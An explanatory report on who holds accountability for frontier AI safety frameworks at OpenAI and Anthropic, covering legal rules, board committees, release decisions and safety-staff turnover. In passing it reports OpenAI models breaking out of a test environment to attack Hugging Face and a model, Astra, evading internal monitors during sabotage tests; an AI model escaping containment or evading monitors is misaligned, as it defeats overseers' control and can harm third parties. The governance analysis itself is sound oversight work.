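# Who is accountable for each AI company's frontier safety framework

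## What it means to be accountable for a safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By March 2026, another 11 companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks.

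Most of these documents are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Google DeepMind pairs each of its thresholds with a level of security against model theft, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. A company tests its model, compares the results with the threshold, adds safeguards if the model has crossed it, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

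That last judgment used to look more automatic. Early versions of the RSP implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that language on 24 February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own pledges to pause. Crossing a threshold now leaves more to someone's judgment, so it matters a good deal who decides.

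### The jobs behind one word

Suppose a company is a week from releasing a model. It has promised customers a date and reserved the computing capacity. Then tests produce worrying but inconclusive evidence that the model has crossed its safety framework's threshold for help with biological weapons. Who assesses the evidence, who recommends what to do, who decides, and who can overrule the decision?

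Several people could truthfully say that they are accountable at that moment, because the word covers at least six jobs:

- Writing the rules. Someone chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier, and someone can change it.
- Assessing the model. A team runs the tests and judges whether the model is over the line.
- Recommending. A person or group reads the evidence and advises management to release, add safeguards or wait.
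- Deciding. Someone has the last word on the release.
- Overseeing the decision. A board or committee learns what management decided and may be able to reverse it.
- Checking compliance. An auditor or other reviewer finds out whether the company followed its own rules.

The framework owner is the person or body answerable for carrying out the framework. The owner may hold several of these jobs without having the authority to make the final decision on a release.

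Commercial pressure can affect the assessment of a model, not just the decision that follows. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the RSP was that crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed. If safety staff can be brought to agree in launch week that the tests were inconclusive, nobody needs to overrule them, and an executive with a veto would have no reason to use it.

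### What outside rules require

Three sets of outside rules affect how a company assigns these roles. The earliest is a voluntary pledge from May 2024, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Companies that signed agreed to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, keep them under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. Each company can choose which roles to assign, and could make a committee responsible.

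California went further and made the framework a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that it carries out these processes. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

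SB 53 does not require a company to name a responsible officer, or even to create the post, and its penalties fall on the company. If the company breaks its own framework, the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Because the state enforces whatever the company wrote, a vague division of responsibility is harder to breach than a precise one. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, which leaves some doubt about whether California could enforce promises that appear only in its RSP.

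The European Union has the most detailed rules on who does what. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool with which companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns responsibility for "systemic risk", the Code's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Signatories must define four responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, and the Code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance for a large company:

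- For oversight, a board committee or another suitable independent body watches over the whole process.
- For ownership, executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- For support and monitoring, at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, backs up and monitors the process, which includes conducting risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development.
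- For assurance, someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board, or another independent body, whether the process is adequate.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must describe how they allocate these resources in the framework they submit to the EU's AI Office. The public may see less, since the Code provides for publishing summarised versions.

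The Code gives separate responsibilities to different people, while the Seoul pledge and SB 53 only call for arrangements. In launch week, an executive with no product to ship would be responsible for the assessment. Commitment 8 has no separate heading for the release decision, which falls most naturally to the risk owner, the same executive who runs research or product. The Code's drafters seem to have accepted this deliberately, on the view that the person whose work creates a danger should have to manage it, with someone else there to check.

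None of the three requires a named person. The Code comes closest, because its model arrangement needs at least one individual executive in the monitoring role, but a job title is enough to satisfy it. As of September 2026, the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included five of the six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show its compliance some other way.

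Illinois's SB 315, a newer state law, has stricter requirements for checking compliance than any of these. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, large developers must hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements.

### Five tests of independence, and a sixth consideration

A job title is little evidence of whether its holder could resist pressure in launch week. Independence here means the extent to which someone can make an unwelcome safety judgment, and act on it, without depending on people who gain from a release. Five tests help measure it.

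The first question is whether the framework owner reports to the executive whose product is waiting to launch. The Code addresses this directly by banning the combination of the monitoring role with research or product work. The owner's financial stake is harder to see from outside. An owner with a large shareholding in the company gains from a successful launch, however scrupulous they are. The Code lists suitable incentives for risk staff among its signs of a healthy risk culture, but sets no rule on pay.

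Accountability also depends on whether the framework's owner can block a release. An officer who must sign off on a release can stop it, but management can ignore an adviser who does identical work on the evidence. Access to the board matters most when the owner lacks this power, because the board may be the only body that can overrule the chief executive. Reporting to the board directly is more useful than sending it a summary that the chief executive has edited.

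SB 53 contributes more to protection from dismissal than to any other test of accountability. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most framework owners. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

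This protection is real, but the threshold for it is high. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An assessor with one ambiguous test result may not meet that threshold. The law also does not give anyone a secure term of office. A company can still replace a framework owner it finds too cautious, as long as the reason is not a protected disclosure.

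These tests all concern a person, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes one for the company. Rohan Sharma, a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, wrote in October 2026 about a situation much like the launch-week case: the safety team wants more testing, sales wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma's test has three parts.

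1. Authority to pause. The company should specify who can stop a release, on what evidence, what must change before work resumes, and who may override the pause. Whoever overrides it should record the reasons before the release, not afterwards.
2. Money to sustain the delay. Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and staff compensation. Sharma offers the 90 days as a stress test and not as a universal standard.
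3. Consequences for bypassing the rules. If management goes around a safeguard, the matter should go promptly to the responsible board committee, with a corrective plan and clear penalties for unauthorised overrides.

A safety officer's power to block also depends on whether the company can afford a delay. An officer with a secure job, a position close to the board and a formal veto can still give way if using the veto would set off a financial crisis. Public frameworks are a poor place to look for evidence of whether a company could absorb a delay, since that evidence would be in its accounts.

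### How outsiders rate the companies

The newest cross-company rating that scores governance is the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI answered a survey before the grading. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

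| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |
| Microsoft | no grade | no grade | no score |
| Amazon | no grade | no grade | no score |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns corporate structure, so the grade is mostly not a direct measure of accountability. One of the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain covers who decides, advises, audits and oversees. The institute took that domain's indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of the frameworks, but had its own panel do the scoring.

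The panel's comments are more useful than the letter grades. Reviewers credited Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the RSP, and for its third-party reviews of compliance. They faulted OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence on a model. They found no clear decision-making authority at Google DeepMind and no stated board power over deployment at Meta. All four comments are directly relevant to launch week. But the reviewers were judging documents, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report about themselves.

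Small differences in the whistleblowing scores deserve little weight. Anthropic, for example, got zero out of ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although the institute's evidence shows that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The reviewers' remarks on conduct deserve more weight. They found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies, most sharply at Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A framework owner deciding whether to delay a launch would probably learn more from how the company treated the last person who objected than from its whistleblowing policy.

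## OpenAI's heads of Preparedness and the people above them

OpenAI has had three heads of Preparedness since October 2023. At first, the head was roughly the person accountable for the Preparedness Framework, as the job title suggests. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the head of Preparedness no part in deciding whether to release a model. An advisory group makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

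### Three heads and a vacancy

OpenAI formed the Preparedness team in October 2023 as one of three groups working on safety, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions*. Aleksander Madry took leave from his MIT professorship to lead it, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him in July 2024 and left the role in 2025. OpenAI then had no named head of Preparedness until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

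| Head of Preparedness | From | Until | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 | July 2024 | About nine months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | 2025 | Under 18 months |
| No named head | 2025 | February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | Unclear since July 2026 | Ten months by December 2026, if still in post |

During the vacancy, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders, and its chair remained responsible for judging the evidence on each model. OpenAI advertised the Preparedness post in December 2025 at $555,000 plus equity. The equity gives the head of Preparedness a financial stake in launches they may need to delay. Most senior people at OpenAI, including those on the SAG, presumably have a similar stake.

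Turnover also makes it hard to say who is responsible for any one rule, or for a mistake in it. OpenAI published its first "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in December 2023, while Madry led the team. It reworded the threshold in April 2025, and in September 2026 it judged for the first time that a model had crossed it.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the report on the technology site TNW, said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. A few weeks earlier, its own models had broken out of a test environment, reached the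 open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the reply to its article on 18 August. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story at that point. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

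In both accounts, senior people handle separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. The difference matters because a risk in one subject can affect the others. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with strong cyber skills, able to act alone for long periods, could get around the company's safeguards and weaken its ability to track every other risk. The Hugging Face attack was an early sign of this. Somebody has to put the findings together, and after July that would be Jain or the SAG.

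The spokesperson's reply did not mention Scandinaro or make clear whether he or anyone else kept the title. OpenAI's May 2026 governance document lists a "Head of Preparedness", but it predates the reported change. The safest reading is that Scandinaro held the post in February 2026 and that Jain was the executive overseeing the work in August.

Another person may rank above Jain. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported on 11 July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. That report is compatible with OpenAI's August statement if Jain reports to that executive. The people who build the models and the people who judge their dangers would then share a boss. The EU Code's model structure does not allow the executive who monitors risk to oversee both groups, but OpenAI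 would comply if it gave the monitoring role to someone else.

### How the team dropped out of the rules

Disbanding the team would have mattered more under the original rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team ran the evaluations, kept a scorecard of risk levels, watched for new kinds of danger and forecast when a model might reach the next level. It sent a monthly report to the SAG, management and the board. Management could change how often the report went out, but the team still reported regularly to the directors without going through the chief executive.

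Appendix B of the 2025 framework, which sets out who decides what, does not mention the team. It makes the SAG responsible for overseeing the framework's design and implementation, and adherence to it, "in partnership with the safety organization leader". Jain fitted that description in August 2026. So the framework's owner at OpenAI is a committee, the SAG, working with the head of safety.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
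|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Runs evaluations and reports monthly to the SAG, management and board | No duties in Appendix B |
| Choice of SAG members and chair | Management appoints them in consultation with the board | Management appoints them |
| Information for directors | Board receives documents without having to ask | Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" and can require reports |
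| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and testing is available |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | OpenAI "deprioritized" them |
| Final decision | CEO or delegate, and the board can reverse it | CEO or delegate, and the board can reverse it |

The chief executive made the final decision in both versions, but the newer one no longer gives the board a say in who joins the SAG or requires documents to be sent to it automatically. OpenAI may still consult directors and send them everything, and a framework that doesn't name internal teams stays accurate after a reorganisation. But directors now have to ask whether the company has kept up the old practice.

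### Launch week at OpenAI

The model in our example is a week from release, and there is worrying but inconclusive evidence that it could help with biological weapons. It would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in this area if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before release, a model over that threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

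Staff first put the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The framework does not specify which staff. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert testing or laboratory studies. Inconclusive evidence favours a deep dive, but the launch schedule may not leave time for one. OpenAI can instead apply the safeguards without settling what the tests show. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

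The next step is a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. That person may also decide without the SAG, since under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". SAG members serve one-year terms and management chooses whether to reappoint them, so the chief executive can overrule a cautious member and replace them when their term ends.

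Directors are the last to be involved. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. However, Appendix B has no waiting period, so the committee could be reviewing a model that is already public. Reversing the decision would then do much less good, particularly if the concern is that the model has been providing dangerous information.

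### The Astra decision

OpenAI faced a real version of this problem in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Critical covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

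Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, the same day as its *Safety overview* (2026).

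To its credit, OpenAI made and published this finding and accepted a delay, even though it had a commercial incentive to avoid such a finding.

The four posts give little information about who was accountable, though. None names the person who approved the release, gives the SAG's recommendation or mentions the SSC. The release required difficult judgments, because the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company was still describing the revision as future work, and two weeks later it cleared a Critical model for release under the Preparedness Framework.

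OpenAI published a good deal about the safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But in its posts, OpenAI described the standard the safeguards had to meet only in general terms and did not identify who set it. OpenAI also disclosed at release that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Under the framework, either the chief executive or a delegate accepted that risk, but the public cannot tell which.

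### Responsibility on the legal side

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. Section 6, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section names no officer, and for release decisions it refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework.

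Regulators may know more than this suggests, because the document is a public summary for EU purposes and the fuller version could assign each of the Code's roles to an individual. Readers of the public version can't tell which executive monitors risk without also running research or products.

Section 7 lists the head of Preparedness as one of seven officers and groups who may propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and determines which changes the document needs. Material changes then go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", but OpenAI does not specify that either must approve them. Lawyers are a natural choice to maintain a compliance document, but the safety staff can only suggest edits to this one, which California can enforce.

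### How independent is the Safety and Security Committee?

The SSC began as a poor check on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he helped to lead it. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman led it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

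The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now in a much stronger position. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls a for-profit company, and each has its own board. Under a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the SSC belongs to the foundation and can halt a model's release. The April 2025 framework had left it to the full board to reverse decisions. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sits only on the foundation's board and not on the company's, so he does not share responsibility for the company's commercial results. Of everyone in OpenAI's decision chain, he comes closest to passing the tests of independence, because he does not report to the chief executive and his committee can block a launch.

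Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has testified that it delayed releases. His testimony is more persuasive than any charter, since many committees never use the powers they have. But he is describing his own committee, and his account would be more convincing if OpenAI published which releases the committee had delayed, for how long and why.

In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors mostly see evidence that management has selected, which weakens their oversight. Christiano's appointment should help, because someone with his background is more likely to notice a missing test and to know what to ask for.

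Critics object that other directors sit on the boards of both the company and the foundation, so they approve the company's plans and are also supposed to scrutinise them. Kolter does not have this conflict, but he presumably needs colleagues' support to stop a release. The committee's independence therefore depends heavily on a few people, and a change of chair could weaken it without any change to the rules. This does not show that the SSC would give way, and Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has not always done so.

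### The October 2026 firings

Directors are also much harder to remove than the staff whose evidence they rely on. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

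The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company with dangerous models needs to control sensitive information, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule while raising a reasonable concern. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 October that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. His resignation, shortly before the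 firings, is even weaker evidence than they are, because it shows that a safety employee wanted stricter controls but is no sign of retaliation.

The firings could make other staff more guarded even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Some of the Preparedness Framework's checks rely on outside evaluators, who learn a lot from frank conversations with employees. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them apparently over dealings with an evaluator, has a reason to say less to evaluators. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR.

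## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers

Anthropic's policy calls for both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve a release, whereas at OpenAI only the chief executive or a delegate has to agree. On paper, this gives the RSO much more authority over the framework than anyone on OpenAI's safety staff has. Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post, first Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan. A co-founder is hard to pressure, but also has an enormous financial stake in the company's launches.

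### From McCandlish to Kaplan

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to designate a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who would make sure that it carried out its commitments. McCandlish held the post for the first year. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Kaplan would take over and that it would hire a separate Head of Responsible Scaling.

It is harder to establish who held either post in late 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to have an RSO but does not name one. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) described Kaplan as chief science officer on 23 November, which shows that he was still at the company but not that he was still the RSO. If he was, he had held the post for just over two years, longer than any of OpenAI's heads of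 Preparedness. The policy's governance section gives no duties to the other post, Head of Responsible Scaling, and an outsider can't tell from it whether anyone has the job.

At the time of the handover, Anthropic also disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its policy page:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
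- It replaced some placeholder tests of a model's ability to act alone without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one subject, it had not designed the tests to include the required safety buffer, which was meant to set off a warning well before a model became dangerous.

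Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The third looks the most serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The company responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval to six months, and it rewrote the parts of the policy it found unclear or unworkable. These changes may well have been right, since a first attempt at such a policy was bound to contain some bad rules, and rushing tests to meet a deadline can make the tests worse. But because the officer can respond to a missed deadline by proposing a later one, somebody else needs to check the officer's work.

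### How the job grew

Version 1.0 covered the RSO in three sentences. Anthropic expanded the role in October 2024, and version 3.4 lists six duties, shown in the first six rows below.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Board approves them after consulting the LTBT | RSO and CEO propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT |
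| Development and release | No stated role for the RSO | RSO approves relevant decisions |
| Contracts | Company checks distribution partners' contracts | RSO reviews major contracts |
| Carrying out the policy | RSO makes sure the company does so | RSO oversees this, including whether it has enough resources |
| Reports of noncompliance | Company promises a reporting policy later | RSO receives and addresses reports |
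| Interpretation | No stated role for the RSO | RSO makes the judgment calls |
| Reporting upwards | RSO reports to the board and the LTBT every quarter, noting any deficiencies | Company updates the board quarterly on noncompliance reports and briefs the LTBT regularly |

The LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic who elect most of its board.

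The RSO has gained a say over releases but no longer has an explicit duty to report problems to the board and the trust every quarter. The quarterly updates in version 3.4 cover possible violations that staff have reported, so directors might not learn through these updates of a deficiency that no employee has reported, even if the RSO knows about it.

The governance section also no longer includes Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, which is close to what Sharma's test requires of a company. Anthropic could certainly pay for a short delay now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the company's stock market filing, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. But it also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a long pause would be difficult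 to reconcile with those.

### Launch week at Anthropic

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. Anthropic already maintains protections against this, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers, so doubtful evidence about whether the launch-week model described earlier crosses the lower threshold would change little. Such evidence is harder to handle at the higher threshold, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

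Under the RSP, Anthropic judges such a risk mainly through a Risk Report, a published assessment covering all of its released models and some internal ones. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak arguments, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The CEO and the RSO receive the draft and the comments, and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the trust with the internal feedback.

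So the board and the trust usually learn of the decision after it is made. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers and one more adds little. This check is sensible because almost any company in a close race could make that argument, and could keep making it as the models got more dangerous.

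One weakness, though, is that the CEO and the RSO seem to be the first to judge whether the argument played "a major role". They would find it hard to hide a bad judgment, because the board and the trust receive the report and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions. The other weakness is that the model might already have been released by the time those people read it.

Timing is a bigger problem because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release, so launch week could easily fall between two of them. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and the RSO still has a general duty to approve relevant releases. But the policy ties approval by the board and the trust to the Risk Report. If a release between reports relied on the same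 argument about competitors, it is unclear whether they would have to approve it.

If Amodei wants to release the model and the RSO refuses, the release presumably cannot go ahead, because it needs both approvals. But the governance section has no procedure for breaking a deadlock and does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO. Sharma raises a similar worry about disagreements between management, the board and the trust, and asks who ensures that the company has obtained the necessary approvals before it proceeds.

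### Who checks the officer?

An employee who thinks Anthropic is breaking the RSP can report it, anonymously or not, to someone other than the RSO. At least one of these recipients must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, and must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It also promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

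These channels depend on employees knowing enough to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Most of them now get a version with minimal redactions, while the full report goes to the group of at least 200. Anthropic says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing workforce. That is plausible, but the change means fewer people can check the RSO's reasoning against all the evidence.

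Outsiders provide two further checks. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the decisions were good, so a release could have every signature and still rest on a poor assessment. Anthropic does not commit in the RSP to publishing the reviewers' findings. The only detailed account of lapses on its policy page, as updated in May 2026, is one Anthropic wrote itself in October 2024.

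The other check is external review of the substance of Risk Reports. Reviewers assess the quality of the reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers, so the RSO cannot choose them alone. Unless the trust requests one, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

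Even then, the review may come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, but has not committed to doing so.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an outside evaluation organisation, has questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such criticism is more useful than a clean compliance review, since the RSO's most consequential judgment is whether the assessment is adequate. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get access similar to an employee's, so evaluators may soon have more information.

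### Dropping the pause pledge

The RSO's judgment matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026, and Kaplan publicly defended the change.

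Anthropic's main argument is that if one company pauses while others press ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still has some narrower commitments. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will also delay if necessary to match them. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

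Critics object to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the new document's basic design principle is flexibility. His description of the change seems right to me. The objection is strong even if Anthropic's argument about competitors is sound, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's next commitment if it drops the last one when it becomes hard to keep.

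The change also affects the RSO's role. In 2023 the officer had to make sure that the company followed its rules, including one to stop. The officer now helps decide whether the company should stop, and is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy. The board has to approve those changes and consult the trust, but it doesn't need the trust's approval.

### Can a co-founder be independent?

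Kaplan's seniority is the best argument for giving him the job. A mid-level safety officer who blocked a launch would be opposing people who control their pay, budget and prospects. As a co-founder, Kaplan can argue with the chief executive on closer to equal terms, can get resources reassigned, and would be very hard to fire. As chief science officer, he should also be able to tell when a test is weak.

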